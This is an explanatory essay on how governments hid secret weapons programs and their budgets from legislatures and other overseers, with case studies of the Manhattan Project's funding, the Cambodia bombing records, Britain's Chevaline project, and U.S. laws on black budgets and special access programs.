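# How Secret Programs and Hidden Budgets Keep Major Capabilities from Overseers

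## What is hidden, from whom, and what traces it leaves

A secret program is a project whose leaders hide its purpose, and sometimes its existence, from outsiders. A hidden budget is the money for such a program, listed under another name in the public accounts or left out of them. Governments have built atomic bombs and biological weapons this way. Companies have used related methods to keep damaging test results from the regulators that license their products. Questions about concealment now also arise for artificial intelligence projects run by states or companies.

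Some of the outsiders are enemies or competitors. Others are *overseers*, bodies entitled to know about a program and to limit it. They include the parliament that approves the money, the other state in a treaty, the regulator, and the company's own board.

### Secrecy against adversaries and secrecy against overseers

Officials usually defend secrecy by naming an adversary, such as a foreign army or a spy service. A "secret" stamp also keeps information from everyone else without a clearance, and officials have sometimes used it solely to hide information from their own overseers.

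In the 1940s doctors attached to the Manhattan Project, the wartime American program that built the atomic bomb, injected plutonium into people to learn how the body distributes and excretes it. In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, the project's former deputy medical director, recommended declassifying one of the resulting reports because he thought it revealed nothing that the existing rules protected. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the next month, overruled him. In the 1990s a presidential inquiry, the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, found the reason in the papers of a declassification officer, who feared "a devastating lawsuit" and the publicity it would bring (*The AEC's Reaction*). In July 1947 an officer at Argonne National Laboratory tried again, reporting that two of the laboratory's division directors thought release would not harm the national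 interest. The Commission still refused, because the reports described experiments on people who stood to gain no medical benefit. A fuller 1950 report on the injections stayed closed to the public until 1971, even though plutonium safety procedures across the industry relied on its data.

This was policy as well as one officer's worry. Deseret News' *Fear of Suits, Bad Publicity Fueled Secrecy* (1994) quotes a 1947 Commission memo that ordered staff to classify papers on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits".

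American rules now forbid officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. An executive order of April 1982 included this ban, and the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Classification prohibitions*, has much the same list for nuclear information. These rules depend on an official's motive, but an official can have several motives at once. Steven Aftergood, who directed the Federation of American Scientists' project on government secrecy, argued in *An Inquiry into the Dynamics of Government Secrecy* (2013) that the principles of classification are too broad to settle individual cases, so bureaucratic self-interest and fear of controversy help determine what officials classify.

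Secrecy meant to keep information from an enemy can also keep it from overseers, even if nobody intends that. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, held that nothing should appear in print that might attract attention to any phase of the work. Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information* (2025) reproduces the passage from his memoir. Groves was thinking of enemy agents reading American magazines, but most members of Congress read the same magazines, and they voted to fund the project without knowing what it was for.

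### Who is entitled to know what

A legislature has the strongest claim to know about secret programs because it grants the *appropriation*, the legal permission to spend a sum on a stated purpose. In principle it may be told everything, though not in public. In the covering letter to its second semiannual report to Congress, the Atomic Energy Commission (1947) acknowledged that the report left out important parts of the program, but said the commissioners discussed them with a joint committee of Congress entitled to information on all the Commission's activities.

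A treaty entitles each party only to certain declarations, certain visits, and enough data to judge whether the other side is complying. The parties negotiate how much data is enough. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept; neither came from a seismologist, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which would have required inspectors.

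Regulators and boards oversee companies. A regulator is entitled to information only on the matters its statute names, such as safety tests, emissions or accounts. A board is entitled to know about the whole company, but directors mostly see what managers choose to show them. Courts are overseers too, because a judge can compel evidence once somebody sues, a prospect that worried the Atomic Energy Commission in 1947.

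The public is the largest overseer but has the weakest claim to see secret records. Anyone may request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act. However, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press explains in *Exemption 1*, agencies may withhold records that an executive order allows them to keep secret, provided they have classified them properly. A record classified to avoid a lawsuit should fail that test, but a requester who has not seen the record would have difficulty showing that it does.

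### Deep and shallow secrets

These rights are of little use to an overseer who does not know there is anything to ask about. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele distinguished shallow from deep secrets in 1988, writing about private dealings such as contracts, and *Deep Secrecy*, by the legal scholar David Pozen (2010), reworked the distinction for governments. A secret is *shallow* when outsiders know it exists but not what it contains, as when people know that an agency is withholding photographs of prisoner abuse but have not seen them. The secret would be *deep* if outsiders had no idea that the photographs existed.

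Pozen treats a secret's depth as a matter of degree that depends on how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and how soon they know it. The number matters partly because each additional person could leak the secret. The sorts of people matter because some are more likely to object. In Pozen's running example, the CIA plots to kill a foreign prime minister. If only the agency's leaders and a few White House officials know, almost all of them have similar training and loyalties. If a few Justice Department lawyers also know, somebody will probably object, because the lawyers' job is to enforce the law that the plot would break. Pozen would still count the plot as a deep secret if the public learned of it immediately after the killing, since by then nobody could influence the decision.

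He does not settle how broadly to describe the secret. During the war every American could assume that the government was developing weapons, but hardly anyone outside physics could have guessed at an atomic one. The Manhattan Project was therefore a shallow or a deep secret, depending on the description. The narrow description seems better for judging oversight, because a senator who knows only that the army is working on "weapons" has no specific question to ask.

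Nearly every power that an overseer holds begins with a question, as when a committee calls a witness or an inspector asks to enter a building. Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010) points out that Freedom of Information requests are hard to write for records that the requester does not know exist. An overseer who asks about a shallow secret may get no answer, but can respond to the refusal by cutting the money or going to court. With a deep secret, nobody asks, so outsiders' capacity for input, oversight and criticism is, in Pozen's words, "not simply inhibited but nullified", and the only remaining safeguard is the good faith of the people inside.

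Deep secrecy also has drawbacks for the people keeping the secret. Outsiders who might have spotted a mistake never come forward, because nothing prompts them to. Insiders who object have few people to raise their objections with, so they may go straight to the press. Pozen thinks this is roughly what happened with the Bush administration's Terrorist Surveillance Program, which the Justice Department lawyer Thomas Tamm exposed by calling the *New York Times*.

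Shallow secrets can still be harmful. The legal scholar Jenny-Brooke Condon has drawn attention to those that conceal illegal or possibly illegal conduct, where everyone knows that the government is withholding something but the law gives them no way to find out what it is. Knowing that a secret exists lets an overseer start investigating, but it isn't enough to uncover the secret.

### Five things to hide

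Keeping a large program deeply secret is as much a physical problem as a legal one, because the program spends money, employs people, uses materials and energy, occupies sites, and eventually tests or produces something. Each of these leaves a *signature*, a trace that outsiders can observe.

| What the program must hide | An ordinary signature |
|---|---|
| Money | A budget line that grows with no visible product to explain it |
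| People | Specialists who stop publishing or miss a conference |
| Materials and energy | Power use far above what the declared industry of a place needs |
| Sites | New roads, fences and large buildings, seen from above |
| Tests or outputs | The tremor of an underground explosion on a distant seismograph |

Hiding one sign of a secret program can create another. In June 1945 the American military refused to let atomic scientists attend a scientific meeting in Moscow. The chemist Irving Langmuir, whom *Time* quoted later that year, thought the refusal should have tipped the Russians off, because the absence of those particular scientists was informative. Remote sites have a similar weakness. In a 1944 memorandum that Wellerstein lists in *Documents from Restricted Data*, the physicist Niels Bohr wrote of great laboratories built for secrecy "in some of the most solitary regions of the States".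 Isolation hides a site from passers-by but not from overhead cameras, and Aftergood (2021), in *Secrecy in U.S. National Security*, observes that anyone can now buy satellite pictures that are in many respects better than the most highly classified ones of the late Cold War.

Most signatures also have innocent explanations. In 1963 seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and a state could muffle a test by setting it off inside a large cavern. The problem is worse for *dual-use* equipment, which serves both civilian and military purposes. Daley contrasts missile silos, which are large, fixed and good for little else, with fermenters, which may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. He places the large computing clusters that train AI models somewhere between the two. They need so many chips and so much power and cooling that they are hard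 to conceal, but a cluster running a commercial product looks the same from outside as one running a military program.

For this reason analysts usually combine many traces, each weak by itself, until few explanations fit all of them. Intelligence services have long worked this way, which is why Groves worried about published scraps of information that revealed nothing individually. Pozen notes that this is awkward for a democracy, because a government that withholds the scraps from foreign analysts also withholds them from its own citizens, who might have put them together for a better purpose.

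### The case for secrecy and the case against

The best argument for secrecy is that inspection reveals more than the thing inspected, which can endanger even a state that has done nothing wrong. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use this to explain why states seldom agree to limit weapons even though arming costs both sides so much. In their model, a state that cheats is caught in any one period with probability $\tau_c$ if it stays closed and with a higher probability $\tau_o$ if it admits inspectors. But opening up can also reduce what the state can expect from a war, from $W_c$ to $W_o$, because inspectors may learn where its forces are and how weak they are. A workable deal needs detection likely enough to deter cheating, and a loss $W_c - W_o$ small enough that the other side is not tempted to exploit it. Sometimes no level of access satisfies both conditions.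 Their most striking case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein's government had nothing to hide, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. Critics of official secrecy such as Aftergood (2008) accept that advanced military technology, intelligence sources and confidential diplomacy all need protection. The argument is weaker as a reason to keep secrets from a legislature, which may leak information but is not itself a military threat.

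The central argument against secrecy is that the people who decide what to hide are the people whom disclosure would embarrass. A commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, in its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* (1997), described secrecy as a form of government regulation whose extent the public cannot know. The commission counted some three million people in government and industry who could classify information. Secrecy also makes policymakers decide without facts that others hold, lets errors survive because no critic sees them, and produces so many secrets that the important ones are harder to guard. A paper from the National Intelligence University (2023) puts the cost of classification at $8.65 billion in 2007 and $18.39 billion in 2017, the last year for which the government reported a figure. Pozen adds what may be the most damaging point, that a shallow secret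 supplies most of the benefits that defenders claim for secrecy. For example, Supreme Court justices can deliberate candidly in private even though everybody knows they are doing it. He allows exceptions, such as a covert operation that would collapse if anyone suspected it, or an unfamiliar virus that officials are still studying while trying to avoid a panic. In each case, however, only the people keeping the secret decide that the exception applies.

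### Exposed to whom?

People may call a secret program "exposed" when a rival, an overseer, or the public learns of it. These events can happen years apart, and their order can make the official reasons for secrecy look strange.

The Nuclear Museum recounts that Klaus Fuchs and David Greenglass were passing information from inside the Manhattan Project to Moscow, while many of the people employed at its sites did not know what they were building until the first bomb fell. Outsiders could not easily tell afterwards who had known. *Time* printed Langmuir's remark about the Moscow meeting but added that he might be giving the Russians too much credit, since there were signs that the bomb had surprised them.

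Overseers can also learn about a secret program without the public learning about it. The Atomic Energy Commission described this arrangement to Congress in 1947, and legislative oversight of secret programs depends on it.

The bombing of Cambodia is an especially perverse case, because the North Vietnamese knew of the strikes before the Senate did. American B-52s attacked North Vietnamese bases there in 1969 and 1970. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Shadow War in Cambodia* describes how officers briefed the missions as strikes on South Vietnam, redirected the aircraft in flight, destroyed the records of the real strikes and filed false ones. Major Hal Knight, who supervised radar crews, received the true coordinates by courier from headquarters in Saigon, while invented ones went into the Pentagon's computers, according to American Heritage's *Not Frivolous, Mr. Chairman*. The North Vietnamese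 knew they were being bombed but could not complain, because they denied being in Cambodia. Whatever diplomatic use the secrecy had, the false records could deceive only people who relied on American records, including the Senate. It heard Knight's testimony in July 1973, three years after American ground troops had openly entered Cambodia.

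## Hiding spending inside other budget lines: the Manhattan Project and the British bomb

The leaders of the Manhattan Project hid its cost mostly behind records that were true but too general to be informative, whereas the officers who hid the bombing of Cambodia used false ones. They charged the bomb to ordinary military budget lines, and when that money ran short, they asked a few senior members of Congress to get more voted without discussion. British governments later used similar methods twice in peacetime.

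### From $6,000 to $2 billion

The American government first spent money on uranium research in February 1940, when it provided $6,000 for experiments at Columbia University, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 1999), a short history published by the Department of Energy. That sum was too small to need hiding. In October 1941 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed the government's wartime research, told President Roosevelt that British scientists thought a bomb was feasible. Roosevelt replied that he could find a way to pay for one, but told Bush not to go beyond research and development without his permission. A month later a scientific committee estimated that separating enough uranium would cost $50–100 million.

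During 1942 the Army's Corps of Engineers took over construction. The Corps knew how to build large plants and had a construction budget that could absorb large payments. Putting the project inside the armed forces also helped keep it secret.

The project soon outgrew the first of these payments. Bush's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, dated 15 December 1942, estimated that the whole program would cost about $400 million, of which $85 million had already come from construction funds controlled by the Chief of Engineers. Bush recommended committing the rest before Congress appropriated it. The Chief of Engineers should be free to sign contracts for more money than he had, paying from any funds under his control. The President should then ask Congress early in 1943 for at least $315 million to reimburse the Engineers.

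Roosevelt approved the program on 28 December 1942. Bush's report itemised $400 million, although Gosling gives the amount as $500 million. Bush warned that nobody could yet estimate the exact cost "even approximately". By the end of the war the project had spent about $2.2 billion, more than five times the $400 million in his report.

Congress granted most wartime military money in lump sums with few line items, so members could not tell from a bill which plants it paid for. The Manhattan Project first drew on a category called "Engineer Service-Army" and later also on "Expediting Production", a fund under the Under Secretary of War whose name could apply to almost any factory in the country.

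### The briefings of 1944

Groves believed that people should know only what their jobs required, and he applied this rule to members of Congress too. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* explains that he could do this only while the project used money already set aside for the War Department. By early 1944, the project's leaders expected to need at least $600 million for the 1945 fiscal year and decided they had to tell somebody in Congress why. Roosevelt ordered a briefing for the leaders of both parties.

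On 18 February 1944 Bush, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, briefed House Speaker Sam Rayburn, majority leader John McCormack and minority leader Joseph Martin in Rayburn's office. Stimson described the project's history and cost, Bush explained the science and the likely destructive power, and Marshall described how atomic bombs might help win the war. The three congressmen promised to steer the money through committee without disclosing its purpose. In June Stimson and Bush repeated the briefing for Senators Alben Barkley, Wallace White, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges, who promised to keep silent and to prevent public discussion.

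*New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson, who reconstructed the episode, found that the participants had tried to keep it out of the written record. In an interview, Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, she describes how one senator was invited by telephone an hour before the meeting and instructed not to tell even his staff where he was going. The money was listed under "expediting production", and the published report on the hearings disguised it with a paragraph about modern equipment for the armed forces. Members questioned other parts of the bill, such as the ratio of officers to maintenance personnel in the air force. Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found no real argument about what the bill contained.

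The two accounts differ on the numbers. The National Counterintelligence Center names seven legislators and gives a figure of $600 million. Edmondson says "seven or eight" lawmakers knew and that they helped pass $800 million. The sums may belong to different stages, since the $600 million was a minimum forecast made before the briefings and the $800 million is what Edmondson understands Congress to have authorised. This is a guess, because neither account mentions the other's figure.

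Even these seven or eight leaders learned of the project late. Stimson went to Rayburn's office almost fourteen months after Roosevelt had approved full-scale plants, and by then construction was far advanced. The leaders could still have refused to pay for the rest, but they had no say in whether construction began.

### What Patterson told the appropriators

Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, had to defend the spending before the committees. On 25 February 1945 he wrote Stimson a memorandum about it, the War Department's *Manhattan District* (1945). The memorandum is probably the best evidence of what the other appropriators knew, because he wrote it privately, within days of the main events, to a superior who needed to know exactly how much Patterson had disclosed.

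Two weeks earlier Patterson had appeared before the House subcommittee on deficiencies, which handled requests for money beyond what Congress had already voted. "Expediting Production" was running short, and he wanted permission to transfer other War Department funds into it. In closed session he said that the Manhattan District needed the money, that the President had ordered the work and that it was extremely secret. When questioned, he said the project had spent $1.2 billion but refused to answer several other questions. The subcommittee raised no objection.

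At earlier sessions of this kind, officials had told the House subcommittee on military appropriations "in a general way" that the project accounted for the size of the requests under both headings, and Marshall had testified about it off the record. Members also heard about the project from their constituents. It employed 120,000 people and was struggling to recruit more, and stories of waste and expensive housing had spread. Patterson reported that Congress was growing impatient with the cost and with being unable to find out officially what the project was.

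### Congressman Engel

The most persistent of them was Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the military appropriations subcommittee. Engel travelled to military sites at his own expense to look for waste. According to Edmondson, Engel realised something unusual was happening in Tennessee because officials would not let him visit. Their refusal turned a deep secret into a shallow one for him. Patterson had talked him out of a trip about a year before the memorandum.

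On 23 February 1945 Engel sent Stimson a letter, which Wellerstein reproduces, repeating rumours that had come close to the truth. Engel had heard that Harvard's president, James Conant, and other scientists had persuaded Roosevelt to back a scheme for "breaking down the atom", and that a barrel of the product would destroy Berlin and keep it burning for a year. He found these statements "fantastic", but he threatened to oppose the budget and air his concerns in public unless the War Department told him the secret.

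Patterson and Groves met Engel the next day in the office of John Taber, another Republican appropriator. Patterson told Engel that dictating such a letter to a stenographer had been indiscreet, then described the project in general terms. By his own account, Patterson said he did not know the nature of the project, and he vouched for it by citing the standing of Bush and of the companies doing the work. Engel replied that his duty as an appropriator was to ask what the War Department was buying with public money, and that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

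Taber and a colleague, Richard Wigglesworth, whom Patterson found "most friendly", suggested a compromise. The department could show Engel a rough breakdown of the costs so far, listing land, roads, housing and industrial facilities. Patterson thought this would satisfy Engel "for the time being" and recommended it to Stimson, who had to decide by Tuesday night because the House would debate the deficiency money on Wednesday.

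The proposal was shrewd. Engel had started out looking for waste, and the breakdown would answer many questions about it. Every figure could be accurate without revealing what the factories made. An auditor could have checked the price of each house in Oak Ridge, the project's new town in Tennessee, and still not known why the Army was building it.

Accounts of the outcome differ. Wellerstein writes that Stimson kept Engel out of the secret and that Engel eventually went along. The National Counterintelligence Center writes that Stimson and Taber persuaded him not to object on the House floor, but only by promising him a visit to some of the project's "outside installations". Later events fit the second version well. In May 1945, Engel and four other members of the House Appropriations Committee, including Taber and the chairman, Clarence Cannon, spent two days touring the Tennessee plants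 with Groves. They came back ready to support the next budget. Groves later wrote that they had been impressed enough to ask whether he needed more money, though Edmondson warns that some of Groves's recollections need "a grain of salt".

### Truman and the Pasco plant

Senator Harry Truman had tried to look into the project earlier. The special committee he chaired on waste in war production decided to inspect the works at Pasco, Washington, where the Army was building reactors to make plutonium, but the War Department refused the visit. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018) recounts that Stimson then persuaded Truman to drop the inquiry. Edmondson sums up Stimson's message as a request for trust. Late in 1943, a *Washington Post* columnist nevertheless wrote that the committee was about to investigate a "half-a-billion dollar"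 War Department project in Washington State. Wartime censors had the item withdrawn before it circulated widely.

Truman became vice president in January 1945 and was still told nothing about the project, although his predecessor, Henry Wallace, had known of the research since 1941 and belonged to the small group that set policy for it. Stimson first told Truman about a new explosive of enormous power on 12 April, the day Roosevelt died and Truman was sworn in. Stimson and Groves gave him a full briefing later that month. By then Truman had to decide what to do with the bomb rather than whether the plant was a waste of money.

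### Did Congress know?

Most members of Congress did not know they were funding the atomic bomb, but those in a position to ask about the money knew a good deal more.

| Members of Congress | When | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Three House leaders | February 1944 | The purpose, the cost and the likely power of the bomb |
| Four senators | June 1944 | Much the same |
| House military appropriations subcommittee | Several closed sessions before February 1945 | That a secret project explained the large requests |
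| House deficiencies subcommittee | February 1945 | That the project had spent $1.2 billion |
| Engel | February 1945 | A general account from Patterson, besides rumours about splitting the atom |
| Engel and four other House appropriators | May 1945 | What the Tennessee plants looked like |

Aides to the appropriators later said that nobody had ever mentioned the bomb. This is consistent with Patterson's memorandum, which describes how officials named the project, its priority and its cost in closed session but refused to say what it was for. The subcommittees did know, however, that they were funding an enormous secret project.

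In his letter (1944) to Groves, Senator Thomas asked for help compiling a legislative history that would explain how so much money could have been spent without Congress's knowledge. He had attended one of the secret briefings himself, and he seems to have found the question awkward. An archive catalogue dates the letter to June 1944, but Thomas was gathering material for a public library, which suggests that he wrote it after the bomb had become public.

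Paying for the plants under "expediting production" was arguably proper, since they made a weapon. But Edmondson describes the earlier money as siphoned from funds meant for other things, and she knows of no later challenge that would have tested whether this was proper. The stronger objection concerns consent, because the legislators who agreed to pay for the bomb could not consult their colleagues, who voted for it without knowing what they were approving. An appropriator who knows only the total can refuse the money but cannot judge whether its purpose is worth it.

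The project's leaders knew the benefits of hiding it from Congress. Wellerstein points out that Germany probably could not have stopped the project even if it had known about it, whereas Congress could have cut the funding or forced a public debate. Gosling calls secrecy a "blessing in disguise" because it let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. Groves committed hundreds of millions of dollars to unproven processes and skipped the pilot plants that a cautious manufacturer would have built first. This may have been the only way to have a bomb ready during the war. But if the processes had failed, Congress would have learned of the risk only after the money was lost.

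The journalist Tim Weiner has argued that the "expediting production" line of 1944 was the first American *black budget*, meaning government spending whose purpose, and sometimes amount, is classified. Britain soon used the same method in peacetime.

### Attlee's £100 million

Clement Attlee, who became prime minister in July 1945, handled atomic policy through small committees of ministers and kept it from the full cabinet. In October 1946 Hugh Dalton, who was in charge of the nation's finances as Chancellor of the Exchequer, and Stafford Cripps, another economic minister, objected that the country could not afford a uranium enrichment plant. Neither man was present on 8 January 1947, when Attlee, Ernest Bevin, Herbert Morrison, A. V. Alexander, Lord Addison and John Wilmot decided that Britain would build a bomb. Attlee later explained that he had not thought some of his colleagues fit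 to be trusted with such secrets.

The Ministry of Supply ran and paid for the British bomb project. It also bought aircraft and munitions for the armed forces, and Parliament could not see clearly from its accounts how much the bomb was costing. In May 1948 Alexander, the defence minister, told the House of Commons in reply to a question that Britain was developing atomic weapons, but gave no details. From then on the bomb was a shallow secret. Any member could have asked what it cost, but hardly anyone pressed the matter.

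Winston Churchill, who had led the opposition throughout, returned as prime minister in October 1951 and was astonished to learn that Labour had spent about £100 million on the bomb without Parliament realising it. He did not make a scandal of it. The program was nearly finished, and Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952.

### Chevaline

The second British case lasted longer and cost far more. Britain's nuclear force from the late 1960s consisted of four submarines carrying American-built Polaris missiles. The Soviet Union was building defences around Moscow that might shoot down the missiles' warheads, so British scientists designed Chevaline, a new front end for the missile with hardened warheads and many decoys. Edward Heath's Conservative government approved the work in 1973. The Labour governments of Harold Wilson and James Callaghan continued it, although many of their own MPs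 opposed nuclear weapons.

Some ministers in those governments knew much more than others. Wilson's full cabinet heard in November 1974 that some improvement to Polaris would go ahead, but ministers had little sense of its scale. Under Callaghan, four ministers handled the project: the prime minister, Denis Healey at the Treasury, David Owen at the Foreign Office and Fred Mulley at defence. Parliament voted the money each year as part of the general defence estimates, which did not name the project. In official statements on defence, the government said only that it would keep Polaris effective, which was true and, like the line about expediting production, gave readers no reason to ask more.

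Francis Pym, the Conservative defence secretary, disclosed the project's existence to the House of Commons on 24 January 1980. He put its cost at about £1,000 million, up from an estimate of £175 million in 1972. Inflation explains much of the increase, but the real cost had still roughly tripled. Labour members learned from Pym what their own leaders had been building, after most of the money had been spent. The improved missiles entered service in 1982.

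In a 1982 report, the Public Accounts Committee, the House of Commons body that examines how departments have spent their money, criticised the Ministry of Defence's management of Chevaline. It also objected that neither Parliament nor the committee had heard until 1980 that so large a project existed or that its cost was running far beyond the original estimate. Keeping the technical details secret was reasonable enough, since a Soviet engineer who knew how the decoys worked could have tried to defeat them. A yearly cost figure would have helped that engineer much less, and it would have let the committee see the overrun in time to question it. After the report, the ministry began to give the committee an annual statement of its largest projects and their costs.

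## Black budgets and special access programs in United States law

Stimson paid for the bomb with the help of seven or eight legislators who promised to prevent a debate. After the war, Congress gradually replaced such private understandings with statutes. These specified which spending the government could leave out of its published accounts and, from the 1980s, which members of Congress it had to tell about that spending.

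### The duty to publish accounts

Article I of the Constitution prohibits drawing money from the Treasury without an appropriation. The same clause, known as the Statement and Account Clause, requires the government to publish "a regular Statement and Account of the Receipts and Expenditures of all public Money" "from time to time". George Mason had asked the Constitutional Convention for a yearly account. James Madison preferred "from time to time", arguing that if the rule demanded too much, officials would get into the habit of doing nothing. His stated concern was practicality, but defenders of secret budgets read the phrase as allowing the government to withhold information. Congress did so as early as 1811, when it voted $100,000 in secret session for taking over parts of Spanish Florida. It did not publish the act until 1818.

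The Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949 made secret funding permanent. Other agencies could transfer money to the CIA with the approval of the president's budget office, so the CIA could spend money that Congress had appropriated to, say, a military service. The CIA did not have to disclose its functions, staff numbers or salaries. The director's signed certificate was a sufficient voucher for confidential spending, so auditors had nothing to check the spending against.

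Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pass-Through and Classified Spending* reports that the Air Force's budget still carries funds for the intelligence agencies, as it has for more than sixty years. In the request for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, this "pass-through" came to $52.3 billion, or 13.4 percent of the department's total. The magazine's publisher, an association that lobbies for the Air Force, complains that the practice makes the service appear to have more money than it does. Attempts to end it, or even to label it more clearly, have failed.

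### The taxpayer who asked for the figures

In 1967 William Richardson, a Pennsylvania taxpayer, asked the Government Printing Office for the accounts that the Constitution required. The Treasury told him about its general statement of receipts and expenditures, which did not show what the CIA spent. Richardson sued, arguing that the 1949 act violated the clause and that he could not vote intelligently without the figures.

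The Supreme Court ruled against Richardson in *United States v. Richardson* (1974), by five votes to four, without deciding whether the act was constitutional. Under an existing precedent, a taxpayer could sue over how Congress taxed and spent if the spending broke a specific constitutional limit. Richardson objected to the secrecy of the accounts rather than to the spending, and he shared his injury with every other citizen. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that perhaps nobody could bring such a case, and wrote that the matter would then belong to Congress and ultimately to the voters.

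Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting, thought the clause created a duty to publish the accounts, and that a citizen denied them could sue, much as a creditor can sue for a debt. His argument seems stronger on this point, since voters can hardly punish Congress for figures they have never seen. But the majority disagreed, which left Congress as the only overseer with the power to demand the accounts.

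### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

A *special access program* is a classified program with stricter access rules than its classification level alone would require. Even a person with a top secret clearance needs separate approval for access to one. These programs multiplied in the late 1970s and 1980s as the Pentagon developed stealth aircraft, and in December 1987 Congress wrote reporting rules for them. The rules, in section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, apply throughout a program's life.

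Under a rule Congress added in 1990, the Pentagon must notify the "defense committees" and wait 30 days before starting a special access program. The defense committees are the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both houses and the two appropriations subcommittees on defense. By 1 February each year, the Secretary of Defense must report on every new program, justify its special status, estimate its total cost, and name existing programs with similar technology or a similar mission. The last requirement matters because few people can see enough secret programs to notice when two duplicate each other.

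A second report, due by 1 March, covers all the programs. It must give the total requested and, for each program, a short description, the main milestones and the actual cost in each past year. It must also estimate each program's total cost and its cost for the current year, the budget year and the four years after that. A committee that kept these reports could see whether the estimate for a given year had grown. The Pentagon must normally notify the committees 14 days before it declassifies anything about a program or changes the program's classification.

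The Secretary may waive any item in these reports, case by case, after deciding that including it would harm national security. The Secretary must then give that information, and the reasons for the waiver, to the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee. There are four such committees and two subcommittees, so this requirement covers at most twelve of the 535 members of Congress.

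The waiver's wording covers information in the reports but not the 30-day rule, so on a literal reading the full committees should still learn that a waived program exists. The Moynihan commission reported in 1997 that, in practice, only committee leaders and occasionally other members and staff were told of waived programs, and only orally, which leaves a new chair no file to read.

An editorial note in the Code lists the February and March reports among duties that an earlier law ended on 31 December 2021, although U.S. Code's *Special access programs* still included the March requirement in August 2026. The note does not mention the 30-day rule or the notice of declassification. Four days before the reports were due to lapse, Congress barred the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence from doing anything that would limit the defense committees' access to classified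 programs within their jurisdiction. This protects committees that ask for information, but they would have received the scheduled reports without asking.

### Closing the gaps between statutes

Congress put that ban in *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures*, a section of the U.S. Code it had created in 2016. These measures restrict information to a list of approved people without the full apparatus of a special access program. Officials could have used them to avoid section 119, so Congress copied most of section 119's rules across. It added one exception, under which the Secretary may start at once and notify the committees within ten days if a 30-day wait would cause "exceptionally grave damage".

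Other departments have followed a similar scheme since 1993, under section 3348 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code. Their waiver is much weaker, because the withheld information still goes to the congressional leaders and committees that would have received the report. In March 2022 Congress added section 3348a, which covers sensitive programs anywhere else in the federal government, including any set up "at the direction of the President". An office may not spend money on such a program until it has briefed the party leaders of both houses.

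| Kind of program | Who normally gets the reports | Who is told after a waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon special access programs | The defense committees | The chair and senior minority member of each |
| Pentagon programs under alternative measures | The defense committees | The chair and senior minority member of each |
| Special access programs in most other departments | Congressional leaders, the committees responsible for the department, and one general oversight committee in each house | The same leaders and committees |
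| Sensitive programs that no other law covers | Four party leaders | The section has no waiver |

Intelligence agencies run "controlled access programs" under separate rules. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs*, enacted in 2022 and amended in December 2024, calls for annual lists of every active and terminated compartment. Compartments divide secret information so that each person sees only what the job requires. Such a list may be more useful to overseers than a long report on one program, because it can reveal the existence of secrets they didn't know to ask about.

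### Acknowledged, unacknowledged and waived

The Pentagon also sorts special access programs by how much it will admit. It confirms that an *acknowledged* program exists, and often what it is for, but keeps the details secret. It does not confirm that an *unacknowledged* program exists to anyone without access, and it may hide the program's funding under a vague or misleading heading. A 1995 Pentagon security manual allowed contractors on unacknowledged programs to use *cover stories* (false accounts of what a site, purchase or organisation is for) and required them to be believable. A *waived* program is an unacknowledged one for which the Secretary has used the waiver in section 119.

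A program can be partly visible to the public. The Navy's public budget documents name "Link Plumeria," although its content is classified. The Aviationist's *FY2026 NDAA* (2025) describes it as a special access program for advanced components and prototypes, and notes that official documents have often presented the Navy's next fighter, the F/A-XX, as a major part of it. The public does not have even a name for an unacknowledged program, and most members of the responsible committees may not have one for a waived program.

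### How much money

For decades the government refused to publish even the total intelligence budget. Aftergood sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act in 1997, and the CIA released that year's figure, $26.6 billion. It published one more total and then stopped. Since 2007, a law passed after the inquiry into the September 11 attacks has required the Director of National Intelligence to publish the total for the National Intelligence Program, which funds the CIA and the other national agencies.

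Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, leaked the budget behind that total, and the *Washington Post* published parts of it in August 2013. The request for fiscal 2013 was $52.6 billion. The CIA's share was $14.7 billion, more than a third larger than the NSA's $10.8 billion. Outside analysts could learn little from the published total about how the agencies divided the money, and they had estimated a much smaller share for the CIA.

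The National Intelligence Program request for fiscal 2027 is $81.9 billion, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026). Congress appropriated $73.3 billion for the program in fiscal 2025, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025). A separate Military Intelligence Program pays for intelligence that directly supports the armed forces. Its fiscal 2027 request is $50.0 billion, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*. (The Defense Department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025.) The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists the fiscal 2026 requests as $81.9 billion for the national program and $33.6 billion for the military one. The military request therefore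 grew by almost half in a year, while the national request stayed flat. The department classifies every detail that might explain the increase.

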